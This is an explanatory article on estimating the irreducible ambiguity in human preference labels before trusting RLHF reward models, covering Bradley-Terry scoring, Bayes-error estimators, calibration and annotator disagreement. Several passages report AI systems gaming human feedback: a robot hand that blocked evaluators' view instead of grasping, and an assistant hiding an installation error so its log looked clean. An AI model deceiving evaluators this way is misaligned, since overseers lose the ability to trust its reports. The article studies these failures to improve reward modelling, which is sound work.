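# Estimating the irreducible ambiguity in human feedback before trusting a reward model

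## Preference labels, reward models and two kinds of ambiguity

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides it into three steps: people judge outputs, a second model learns to imitate those judgments, and developers train the original system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all used RLHF on their chatbots. People most often judge by choosing between two outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that comparing two answers is usually easier than writing an ideal one. Qualities such as tone or politeness also have no single correct answer to copy.

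A choice between two outputs gives limited information, though. Another person might have chosen differently, and the person who did choose may have missed something important about one of the outputs. Each problem limits a different part of what a model can learn from such choices, but a measurement of one can look a lot like a measurement of the other.

### From a choice to a score

An evaluator typically sees a prompt with two responses side by side. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use what they remember about a user, participants used a five-point scale to rate which response they would rather receive, from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Nathan Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that Anthropic's scale for its early Claude models had eight points and no tie option, so evaluators had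 to favor one response.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the judgments in NVIDIA's open dataset of about 40,000 comparisons were collected and processed. Three to five people independently judged each comparison on a scale from −3 to +3 without a zero, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. The researchers then kept the three judgments closest to one another, dropped comparisons where even those three lay more than two points apart, and averaged and rounded the rest. They kept comparisons that rounded to zero in the public release but excluded them from the training data for reward models.

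A preference label is one evaluator's record of which of two outputs they prefer. By the time training starts, most developers have reduced each comparison to a "chosen" and a "rejected" output. A reward model learns from these labels to score outputs. Developers usually build one by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with one that produces a single number, and training the whole model until it scores chosen outputs higher than rejected ones.

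To get from choices to scores they need an assumption about how choices come about. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two outputs. Equal scores give a probability p of one half, and p approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Solving for the gap gives r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p)), so a 70/30 split among evaluators means a gap of about 0.85, and a 90/10 split means about 2.2. Training minimises the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If 70 of 100 evaluators choose A, this average is smallest when the gap is about 0.85, so training turns a split among evaluators into a difference between the outputs' scores.

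The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them. If A beats B 70/30 and B beats C 70/30, the score gaps add up to about 1.7, and the model predicts that A will beat C about 84/16, whatever people would actually choose. The model also treats all evaluators as sharing one set of preferences, which Liu and colleagues identify as unrealistic for most datasets. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature".

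Developers use the scores in several ways. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, where the system generates N responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, developers generate perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tune the system on the winners. Reinforcement learning goes further and updates the system step by step to raise

expected score − τ × (divergence from the starting model)

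where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is there because a system that is free to chase the score may drift into outputs where the reward model is wrong. Some methods, direct preference optimisation among them, skip the separate reward model but keep the Bradley-Terry link between choices and scores. All of these extend the evaluators' judgments to a vast number of outputs that no evaluator ever saw, so a systematic mistake in the labels can spread a long way.

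### The lowest error any predictor of labels can reach

People sometimes disagree about outputs with their own earlier judgments, as well as with one another. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. They were more consistent where they had first said "much better" (73.9%) than where they had said "slightly better" (58.6%). The sample is small, but if people change their preferences anywhere near that often, no reward model can predict all of their labels.

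Two definitions make the limit exact. Let x stand for a comparison, meaning a prompt with a first and a second output. The soft label η(x) is the probability that an evaluator drawn at random from a stated population prefers the first output. If seven of ten evaluators choose it, 0.7 is a rough estimate of η(x). A predictor that has to name one output does best to name the majority's favourite, and it is then wrong about the next evaluator with probability η(x) or 1 − η(x), whichever is smaller. The average over all comparisons is the Bayes error:

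Bayes error = E[min(η(x), 1 − η(x))]

*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) defines the Bayes error as the lowest expected error any classifier can achieve. For two-way choices, this is the average of the smaller of η(x) and 1 − η(x), where η(x) is the probability that a labeler prefers the first response. Four comparisons with soft labels of 0.95, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 contribute 0.05, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, which average about 26%. The highest expected accuracy a reward model could reach on fresh labels for these comparisons is therefore about 74%. Nobody observes η(x) directly, so researchers have to estimate the Bayes error from a limited number of labels per comparison.

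This error, which textbooks often call irreducible, depends on several things, starting with the inputs the predictor gets. The survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) gives an example of two classes that overlap when a learner has one measurement of each item but separate cleanly when it has two. Similarly, suppose half of a population always prefers the shorter of two answers and the other half always prefers the longer. A predictor that is given only the answers will be wrong half the time, but one that is also given the evaluator's identity can always be right. Extra inputs cannot raise the overall Bayes error, but they can make a particular case harder to predict. In an example from *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty, a property's recorded features make a sale very unlikely, but adding the fact that it is a Park Avenue penthouse moves the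 chance of a sale towards even.

Preference labels also depend on who the annotators are and what instructions they receive. In NVIDIA's dataset, annotators from one vendor mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near −2 and +2, while labels from another vendor clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained their annotators differently, but the second vendor handled the multilingual prompts, which may have been easier, so the cause is unclear. The vendors' labels differ here in strength of preference, not its direction, so the difference can't be converted directly into a Bayes error. The instructions also told annotators to consider whether code had enough comments. Without that instruction, some labels for the same code would presumably have been reversed.

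Estimates of ambiguity also depend on the conditions under which people label. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of images for testing image classifiers. Its original labels in effect describe the full-size photographs, before its makers shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels. A later project, CIFAR-10H, collected about 50 labels per image from people who saw only the shrunken versions. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the Bayes error estimated from the CIFAR-10H labels is higher than the error an existing classifier makes on the original ones. Because the Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can achieve, this estimate can't be the limit for the original labels. It is the limit for labels given by people who saw only the shrunken images.

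So the Bayes error limits how well a model can predict labels from a given source, but not how well it can find the intended target. That target is the ranking of outputs that the people in charge want, as judged with all relevant information under the intended criterion. This definition follows *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), which distinguishes this considered judgment from the choices that evaluators with limited attention make. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards a confident answer even when it is wrong. If most labellers do so, a reward model can predict their labels very well by giving high scores to confident wrong answers.

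### When more labels would not help

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer, up to differences that do not matter. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) starts from the fact that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. This ambiguity is harmless for a given use if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. For example, scores of 1 and 2 for two responses fit the same choices as scores of 11 and 12, and the same response ranks higher either way.

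Reward functions that fit the same labels can disagree about which output is better, even when nothing is hidden from anyone. Suppose 60% of people choose A and 40% choose B, each picking the one they like more. B does more good in total if the 40% care a great deal and the 60% hardly care, but A does if it is the other way round. The labels are split 60/40 in both cases. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) makes the general point that populations whose preferences differ fundamentally in terms of welfare can produce identical comparison data.

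Partial observation, where the evaluator sees only part of what bears on an output's value, also causes the same problem. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that people trained to grasp an object by judging flat images. The hand learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, because the evaluators could not tell the difference from the images. Casper and colleagues add that limited time or attention can have much the same effect even when all the information is available.

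Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse whether evaluators' choices still identify what they value when they see only part of what happened. If evaluators see everything and choose by a rule of the Bradley-Terry form, their choice probabilities determine the total value of every possible sequence of events up to a constant, which is enough to determine the best behaviour. If they have to guess at what they cannot see, their choice probabilities may not be enough, because some changes to those values can leave every probability unchanged (the "return ambiguity"). In the paper's leading example, an AI assistant runs commands to install graphics software, and an evaluator compares two versions. The installation hits an error in both, but in one the assistant has hidden the error message from the user. An evaluator who takes a clean log as a good sign prefers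 that version.

### Agreement without correctness

Disagreement and missing information can occur together or apart. The four cases below are invented, with 100 evaluators in each.

| | Majority matches the intended target | Majority misses the intended target |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators agree (96 to 4)** | Two answers to a sum, one of them plainly wrong. 96 choose the right one. | Two backup scripts. Script A prints "Backup complete" but saves an empty file. Script B saves the data and prints two harmless warnings. 96 choose A. |
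| **Evaluators split (60 to 40)** | Two accurate explanations of a tax rule, where the developer wants brevity. 60 choose the shorter. | Two answers about combining medicines. The friendlier one leaves out a dangerous interaction that only some evaluators know of. 60 choose the friendlier. |

If we use these shares as the soft labels, each case in the upper row contributes 4% to the Bayes error and each case in the lower row contributes 40%, regardless of column. The Bayes error is high for the tax rule, even though a majority vote gives the developer the right answer, and low for the backup scripts, where the majority is wrong.

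In the backup script example, the evaluators read what each script prints, but nobody opens the saved file. The four who choose B do so because they like detailed output, so their dissent is not evidence of the fault. A split of 96 to 4 corresponds to a score gap of about 3.2 in A's favour. A reward model that learns this gap will mispredict about 4% of new labels, which is the Bayes error, so no model could predict the labels better. Adding a thousand similar evaluators would only make the 96% estimate more precise. Filtering out comparisons with large disagreement does not help either. Wang and colleagues do this partly because disagreement suggests that annotators missed something important. That is sensible in the medicines example, where people who know about the interaction disagree with people who do not. Here almost everyone agrees, so the comparison goes into the training data as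 a clear example. Best-of-N sampling will then favour scripts with tidy messages, and reinforcement learning will train the system to write them, whether or not the scripts save anything.

If script A had saved all the data, the evaluators would have seen the same messages and split 96 to 4 again. Their labels therefore fit both a world in which A is the better script and one in which it is useless. One person could find out which is true in a minute by opening the file. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a simplified version of this. In its construction, every training example is a coin flip from one region, but the answer of interest depends on a hidden bit that affects labels only in another region. More flips don't reduce the uncertainty at all, while a single observation from the other region removes it. On this account, whether uncertainty is reducible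 depends on which data one may collect.

The lower row also contains two different kinds of comparison with the same result. Both split 60/40, and the Bradley-Terry model turns both splits into a gap of about 0.4. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the outputs are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. The tax explanations are close in value, while the medical answers are far apart and their small gap reflects how few evaluators knew what to look for.

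Some researchers think repeated labels on the same comparisons can be used to find the lowest error a reward model could reach, and so to tell when further work on predicting the labels is pointless. Others think evaluators disagree because they want different things or have not settled what they want, so treating disagreement as noise around one shared preference throws away information. Still others think the more serious problem is what evaluators could not see, which can leave the intended target undetermined even when they all agree.

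## The case that repeated labels reveal the lowest possible error

The optimistic view of repeated labels rests on an old result about voting, Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose five people compare two answers to a factual question. Each picks the better answer 70% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently of one another. The chance that at least three of the five pick the better answer is

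0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84

where the terms cover five, four and three correct votes. With 25 such people the majority is right about 98% of the time, and the figure keeps rising towards certainty as more people vote. If evaluators of AI outputs are like these people, the majority converges on the intended target and the minority's votes measure noise. Enough labels on the same comparisons would then show how much noise there is, and a reward model whose error has come down to that level has learned what the labels offer.

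### When disagreement is only noise

Under these assumptions, an excellent reward model can match a mediocre share of labels. If every evaluator is right 70% of the time on every comparison, the Bayes error is 30%, and the best predictor of labels always picks the better output. A model that picks the better output in a share q of comparisons will match 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, of fresh labels. A model that matches 66% of labels therefore picks the better output in 90% of comparisons, and one that matches 70% picks it in all of them. Without an estimate of the Bayes error, a developer who sees 66% can't tell whether the model is poor or excellent.

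Careless labelling is consistent with this account too. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model an annotator who considers some comparisons properly and flips a coin on the rest. Suppose 90% of attentive people prefer output A, and annotators attend to 80% of comparisons. A then gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82% of the votes. Carelessness raises the Bayes error from 10% to 18%, but A keeps its majority, since coin flips can only pull the vote towards an even split. That is reassuring, because the same paper cites work that estimates noise at above 20% in many preference datasets.

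The argument uses independence in two ways. First, the labels on a comparison have to be separate draws from the same population, so that their split estimates the soft label. Developers can largely arrange this through how they collect labels. Second, the better output has to win the vote on each comparison, which no collection procedure can guarantee. An average accuracy of 70% isn't enough, because if all evaluators go wrong on the same 30% of comparisons, five of them do no better than one. Critics of this view worry about that possibility most. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) similarly notes that, in test sets, combining several people's labels greatly reduces variance, but nobody knows how far the combined labels are from the true answers.

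### Averaging the minority's share

One way to look for the Bayes error is to train better and better models and see where their error stops falling. A plateau may reflect the models rather than the labels, though. Ishida and colleagues leave out the model altogether. The best predictor is wrong about a comparison with probability min(η, 1 − η), so they simply average this over n comparisons. The result is the direct estimator:

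estimated Bayes error = (1/n) × Σ min(ηᵢ, 1 − ηᵢ)

If the soft labels are exact, the estimator is unbiased, and its precision depends only on the number of comparisons. With 95% probability, it lies within about 2.1 percentage points of the true value for 1,000 comparisons and within 0.7 points for 10,000. It needs only the soft labels, not the prompts or outputs, so a company could calculate it from vote counts without sharing any user's conversation. In simulations where Ishida and colleagues knew the true value, the estimator came close to it with small samples, while a neural network needed far more data before its test error approached that value.

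Developers could compare a reward model's error with this estimate. If the error is close to it, more work on predicting the same labels is a waste of money. If the error is below it, the comparison is flawed, because a predictor that hasn't seen the test labels can't beat the Bayes error on average. The model may have seen those labels during training, or the estimate may describe different labels from the ones in the test.

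Ishida and colleagues also applied the estimator to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, treating acceptance as a yes-or-no label. They turned reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance and got Bayes errors between 6.8% and 9.6% for the years 2017 to 2023. Ushio and colleagues, who repeated the analysis with later years included, describe the result as the chance that an ideal reviewer wrongly rejects a good paper or accepts a bad one. But the labels are the conference's decisions, so the estimate measures how well anyone could predict those decisions from the scores. It also measures mistakes about paper quality only if the decisions are independent, mostly correct readings of quality. Concluding that a reward model has found the intended target because it predicts labels as well as possible requires the same assumption about its labels.

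### Why a few votes make comparisons look clearer

Nobody has exact soft labels, so Ishida and colleagues use the share of votes among m evaluators in their experiments. This substitution makes the estimate of the lowest possible error too low.

If 60% of the population prefers A in a comparison, the true contribution to the Bayes error is 0.40. The smaller share among three evaluators underestimates this on average. All three agree with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, and the smaller share is then 0. Otherwise they split two to one, and the smaller share is 1/3. The expected estimate is 0.72 × 1/3 = 0.24, which is 60% of the true value.

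The reason is that the estimator decides which side is the minority after seeing the votes. B's share of the three votes averages exactly 0.40. But in 35% of samples B happens to win, and the estimator then records A's share, because it is smaller. Swapping a larger number for a smaller one can only lower the average. In mathematical terms, min(η, 1 − η) is a concave function, shaped like a tent with its peak at one half, and the average of a concave function over noisy inputs is never higher than its value at the average input. Working out the binomial probabilities for other cases gives the following expected contributions:

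| True soft label | 1 vote | 3 votes | 5 votes | 10 votes | 50 votes | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.254 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.298 | 0.353 | 0.395 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.313 | 0.377 | 0.444 | 0.50 |

With one vote per comparison, the smaller share is always zero, so the estimate of ambiguity is zero even when people disagree. With three votes, a comparison that splits the population 70/30 and one that splits it evenly give almost the same estimate on average. Adding comparisons doesn't correct this downward bias, so even a million comparisons with three votes each would give a precise estimate that is too low. A developer who trusted it would conclude that the reward model had plenty of room to improve when it might have none.

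Ishida and colleagues found a way around this in principle. If someone knows which output the population favours in each comparison, the other output's share of the votes is an unbiased estimate of the minority share, even with one vote per comparison. But identifying those favourites is most of what a reward model is for, so in practice, as they say, only the biased estimate is available.

### How fast the bias shrinks

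Ishida and colleagues proved that the bias disappears as the number of votes grows, but their guarantee is weak at realistic numbers. Ushio and colleagues later proved a sharper one. The shortfall is never more than the average, over comparisons, of the smaller of two terms:

η(1 − η) / (m × |2η − 1|)  and  √(π / 2m)

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/m, but its size depends on how close the vote is. It is about 0.11/m for a soft label of 0.9, 1.2/m for 0.6 and 12.5/m for 0.51. At an even split it is infinite, leaving only the second term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many votes for a lopsided comparison and four times as many for an even one. Their simulations support this. The bias fell roughly as m to the power −0.91 with two partly overlapping classes, and as m to the power −0.50 when every item was an even split.

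To show the improvement, Ushio and colleagues used the CIFAR-10H images, sorted into two classes (animals and everything else), with about 50 labels per image. They calculate that the earlier guarantee allows a bias of up to 0.557, which is no guarantee for a quantity that can't exceed 0.5, while their own allows at most 0.00276. The formula that Ishida and colleagues print for the earlier guarantee has an extra factor of two and gives about 0.41, which is hardly more useful.

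Calculating that figure requires an upper limit on the Bayes error. If the Bayes error is tiny, few items can be close to an even split, so the fast term dominates. Ushio and colleagues use 0.05%, the error rate of a Vision Transformer, a strong image classifier, on the original CIFAR-10 labels. But the 50 votes come from people who saw only the shrunken images, so the Bayes error for those votes is higher. Using 1.2%, which another researcher calculated from the votes for a similar task, raises the guarantee to about 0.016. That is about 35 times smaller than 0.557, rather than over 200 times smaller.

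The bound is much looser for preference data because nobody has a reward model with an error rate of 0.05%. If the best available model mispredicts 30% of fresh labels, the same formula with 50 votes per comparison guarantees only that the bias is below about 0.16. With three votes, the bound is above 0.5 and therefore uninformative.

Some evidence suggests that near-even splits are common. In their study of annotators, Liu and colleagues plotted the probability that people prefer the chosen response over the rejected one in four preference datasets. In three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), most comparisons were nearly even, while in the fourth, Skywork, most were clear. For some of these datasets, the probabilities come from recalibrated reward models rather than from votes, so the plots are not independent evidence of what people would choose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor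 Guidance* (2026) found that the spread of soft labels differs substantially between four datasets, which is a reason not to apply one dataset's estimate to another.

Repeated votes are also scarce. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments per comparison, and notes that many open datasets lack them because each annotator rates a different set of responses. Even datasets with repeated votes often have only a few per item. For texts with about three emotion labels each, Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated accuracy ceilings that correspond to errors from 0.258 to 0.391, with the direct estimator at the low end.

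Estimating the lowest possible error also requires choosing how to count ties. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* counts a tie as half a vote for each side, while *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* leaves ties out of one of its datasets. If two of five evaluators prefer A and three call it a tie, the half-vote rule gives B a share of 0.3. Leaving out the ties gives B a share of zero, so the comparison looks unanimous. Neither rule is wrong, but they produce different labels, so a reward model's error has to be measured under the same rule as the lowest possible error.

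### When the votes come from somewhere else

The bias from few votes makes the estimate too low, but other distortions can make it too high. The clearest case is CIFAR-10H, where the estimated limit was higher than a real classifier's error. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the classifier, a Vision Transformer, had overfitted to the test images, so they tried a version of the test set without near-copies of training images, and then a newly collected set of similar images. The classifier did worse on the new set, so there may have been some overfitting, but its error was still below the estimate.

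They then kept the test images but drew a new label for each at random from its CIFAR-10H votes, and scored the classifier against those labels. Its error rose to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly above, as it should. On a second dataset, of small grey images of clothing, they collected the repeated votes themselves and scored a simpler classifier the same way. Its error was 3.85%, against an estimated Bayes error of 3.48%. The estimator works when the classifier's error and the Bayes error are both based on the same votes.

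Developers of reward models can easily estimate the limit from one kind of label and test on another. They might collect ten careful judgments on each of a few hundred comparisons, estimate the limit from those, and then test the reward model on ordinary crowd labels. Filtering can create a similar mismatch. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, for example, keeps only the three judgments closest to one another for each comparison. If five people give scores of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2, the filter keeps the first three, and a comparison where 40% of the votes went the other way becomes unanimous. Vote shares calculated after filtering therefore depend partly on the filter.

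### Reading the limit off a reward model

Repeated votes are expensive, so a reward model could supply the soft labels instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it already gives a probability p for every comparison. If these probabilities are accurate, averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p over a large dataset estimates the lowest possible error with little extra computation.

The trouble is that these probabilities depend on the scale of the scores. Khandale (2026), in *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy*, analysed what happens when a developer divides a classifier's scores by a constant T, called the temperature. This is the most common way to adjust a neural network's confidence. It never changes which answer the network favours, so it can't change the error rate. But the estimate becomes

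average of sigmoid(−|score gap| / T)

which rises steadily from 0 to one half as T goes from zero to infinity. A reward model with a gap of 0.85 on every comparison would put the Bayes error at 30%. Halve the temperature and the figure is 15%; double it and the figure is 40%. The model makes the same choices throughout. By picking T, one can get any answer between 0 and 50%.

The effect is large in practice too. Khandale varied T between 0.25 and 5 on eight two-way image tasks. When the task was telling animals from artifacts, the error rate stayed at 1.45% while the estimated Bayes error went from 0.15% to 19%. On each task, the largest estimate was between 56 and 980 times the smallest. Khandale didn't test reward models, but the formula applies to any model that turns a score gap into a probability this way.

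Khandale found that the estimate did not level off or otherwise stand out at the temperature with the lowest calibration error, and it kept rising past that point. Calibration is a natural basis for choosing the temperature because a model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, among comparisons where a calibrated model gives the favoured output a 70% chance, evaluators choose that output 70% of the time.

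Even perfect calibration wouldn't be enough to estimate the Bayes error accurately. Ushio and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes that are completely separable, so the Bayes error is zero. A predictor that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, since half the items belong to each class, but it yields an estimate of 50%.

Less extreme models have the same problem. Suppose a reward model gives its favoured output a 70% chance of being chosen in every comparison. In half of the comparisons everyone chooses that output, and in the other half only 40% do. The average is 70%, so the model is calibrated, and the estimate of the Bayes error from its probabilities is 30%. The true Bayes error is the average of 0% and 40%, or 20%. The 30% is the model's own error rate. A calibrated model that favours an output with probability p is wrong 1 − p of the time, so the average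 of 1 − p across comparisons always equals its error rate. A developer therefore can't use this estimate to tell how much of a calibrated model's error is unavoidable.

Ishida and colleagues plugged a neural network's own probabilities into the formula and usually got estimates below the true Bayes error, which they attributed to the network's overconfidence. Training the network on soft labels removed the underestimate, but that requires having soft labels.

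Published calibration tests may not settle the question either. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measures the calibration of Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench 2, which gives four responses to each prompt and records which one is correct. A model could do well on this test because its probabilities match how often a response is correct, even if they poorly predict how often evaluators choose it.

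### Using only the order

Ushio and colleagues' remedy is isotonic calibration, which uses only the order of the distorted soft labels. It needs one fresh label per comparison from the population of interest. The method sorts the comparisons from lowest to highest distorted soft label, then finds the non-decreasing sequence of numbers closest to the fresh labels in squared error. These numbers replace the distorted soft labels in the direct estimator.

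With eight comparisons sorted this way, the fresh labels might be 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, where 1 means that the evaluator chose the first output. Wherever a 1 comes before a 0, the method averages neighbouring labels until the sequence never decreases. The result is 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 1. The smaller shares are 0, 0, 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, which average 25%. Eight labels are far too few for a real estimate, but the example shows how single votes on similar comparisons can substitute for repeated votes on the same one.

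Ushio and colleagues prove that the estimate converges on the true Bayes error if the distorted soft labels put comparisons in the same order as the true soft labels. Changing the temperature doesn't prevent convergence, because it doesn't change the order. In a simulation without added noise, the estimates were still almost indistinguishable from the true error as long as fewer than about 2.5% of pairs were out of order.

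The guarantee also allows for random noise on top of the distortion, but it then includes a noise term that doesn't go away with more comparisons. If each soft label is the share of m votes, the noise can have a standard deviation of up to 1/(2√m), which is 0.29 for three votes. Isotonic calibration corrects systematic distortion but doesn't remove the noise that comes from having few votes.

A reward model may not meet this condition. It has to rank comparisons correctly by how the population would split, and a model that misses something evaluators care about won't. In the example above, the model gave 70% both to comparisons that split 100/0 and to comparisons that split 40/60. It can't order them, so isotonic calibration would leave the estimate at 30%. With plenty of fresh labels, the method turns the reward model into a calibrated one, so the estimate is the recalibrated model's error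 rate and can't be below the Bayes error. Estimates from the vote shares of a few evaluators err on the low side. A developer with both estimates could put the Bayes error somewhere between them, provided that all the labels come from the same population, although with three votes the gap might be wide.

These methods are hard to check on real data because nobody knows the true Bayes error. Ushio and colleagues use a test called FeeBee, which replaces a known share ρ of the labels with coin flips. This should raise the Bayes error from its original value E* to ρ/2 + (1 − ρ)E*, and the test penalizes estimates outside the possible range. Isotonic calibration and an older method called Platt scaling were among the best methods on most of their datasets. However, before any labels are replaced, the possible range runs from 0 to the error of the best known classifier. That error is tiny for images,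 which makes the test strict, but a good reward model might be wrong on 30% of preferences, so any estimate between 0 and 30% would pass at that stage.

*Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) extends the method to the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes, and to AUC, the chance that a random positive item ranks above a random negative one. The balanced error rate adds little for ordinary comparisons, because if developers randomise which output comes first, both labels are equally common and the lowest balanced error rate equals the Bayes error. It would matter more for yes-or-no labels where one answer is rare, such as flags on unsafe outputs.

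### Agreement between evaluators is not the ceiling

A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two evaluators agree, though many researchers treat that rate as the highest accuracy possible. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this mistake in journal articles, university lectures and the slides of well-known textbook authors. In the 70/30 case, two evaluators both choose the favourite with probability 0.49 and both choose the other output with probability 0.09, so they agree 58% of the time. A predictor that always names the favourite agrees with each of them 70% of the time, because the evaluator's choice is then the only source of noise.

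Richie and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated annotators who label items at random according to a known probability. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels scored 0.67 against the annotators on F1, a common measure of accuracy, while the annotators scored 0.58 against each other. The model often still scored higher when the two annotators had different thresholds. It could score lower when the researchers withheld a variable that the annotators were using. This is presumably why the claim looked true for so long, because older models missed a lot of what people respond to. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems whose scores exceeded the agreement between their annotators.

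The mistake can lead people to stop improving a model too early. In one case they describe, researchers built a new dataset of word similarities partly because models had reached the level of human agreement on the old ones, even though the models may still have had room to improve there. In the example above, a developer who stops work on a reward model at 58% gives up 12 points.

Agreement is still useful, because two votes per comparison are enough to estimate it without bias. If the average agreement rate is a, the highest possible accuracy lies between

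a  and  (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If two annotators agree 58% of the time, the highest possible accuracy at predicting a single label is between 58% and 70%. It is 70% if every comparison splits 70/30, and 58% if 16% of comparisons are unanimous and the rest split evenly, since no one can beat chance on an even split. For 65% agreement, the range is 65% to 77%. Agreement therefore equals the ceiling only when every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, and finding where a dataset lies in the range requires more votes per comparison.

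The ceiling also depends on what counts as a correct prediction. Many test sets score a model against the majority of several votes. If every comparison splits 70/30 and the test uses the majority of five votes, the best possible accuracy is 84%, because a majority of five picks the more popular response more often than a single vote does. A reward model that scores 84% on that test and one that scores 70% against single labels may be equally good.

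## The case that disagreement reflects different people or unsettled preferences

The jury theorem applies only if one answer is better than the other. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) place labelling tasks on a scale. It runs from questions with a single observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, to questions that people can answer only from their own experience and beliefs, such as whether a remark is sexist. They treat disagreement as noise at the first end and as information at the second.

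They also warn against forcing people to agree. In a case they recount, researchers classifying violence on television aimed for high agreement between coders and got it, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as an action series about a Texas Ranger. The Bayes error of those labels was presumably low, because the coders applied strict rules instead of judging violence as viewers would understand it.

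### Three explanations for a split vote

Suppose someone who has just lost their job asks a chatbot for help. Response A lists the steps for claiming unemployment benefits, and response B mostly offers comfort. If 60% of evaluators say A is more helpful and 40% say B is, they could disagree without any of them making a mistake.

Evaluators may disagree because they want different things. If 60% would want practical steps in a given situation and 40% would want comfort, and both groups would still want the same thing next month, the split reflects heterogeneity, meaning stable differences in what evaluators prefer.

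Annotators may also read the criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Two annotators could therefore agree on what each response would do for the user and still choose differently.

Raters may instead have no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish two cases. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view and responds only because the task requires it. A constructed preference is a view that someone forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so it may differ next time.

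A developer should respond differently to each source of disagreement. Stable differences in preference may justify giving different users different responses. If labelers interpreted the task differently, they need clearer instructions. Labels from people with no view are best left out.

### Opinions that appear when someone asks

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side two years later, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If some people have fixed opinions and the rest flip a coin, then about 6 in 20 have fixed opinions, and half of the other 14 take the same side again by chance.

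Answers from 1956 predicted answers from 1960 as well as answers from 1958 did. If people had really been changing their minds, the older answers would normally have been less informative. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity, Converse's mixture of fixed opinions and coin flips fitted the data almost perfectly, and he estimated that less than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The mixture fitted other questions less well.

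Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, reviews the dispute that followed. Several researchers blamed vague questions rather than the people answering them. Converse had replied that people who brought up a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers to the same questions about it, so the questions worked for people who cared. Smith doubts that there is a sharp line between having an attitude and having none, but he cites strong evidence that people give opinions they would rather not give. In a 1978 experiment, 4.7% of people said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, but 22.4% did when the question offered that answer. Preference scales without a tie option, like the one Anthropic used for its early models, give evaluators no such option.

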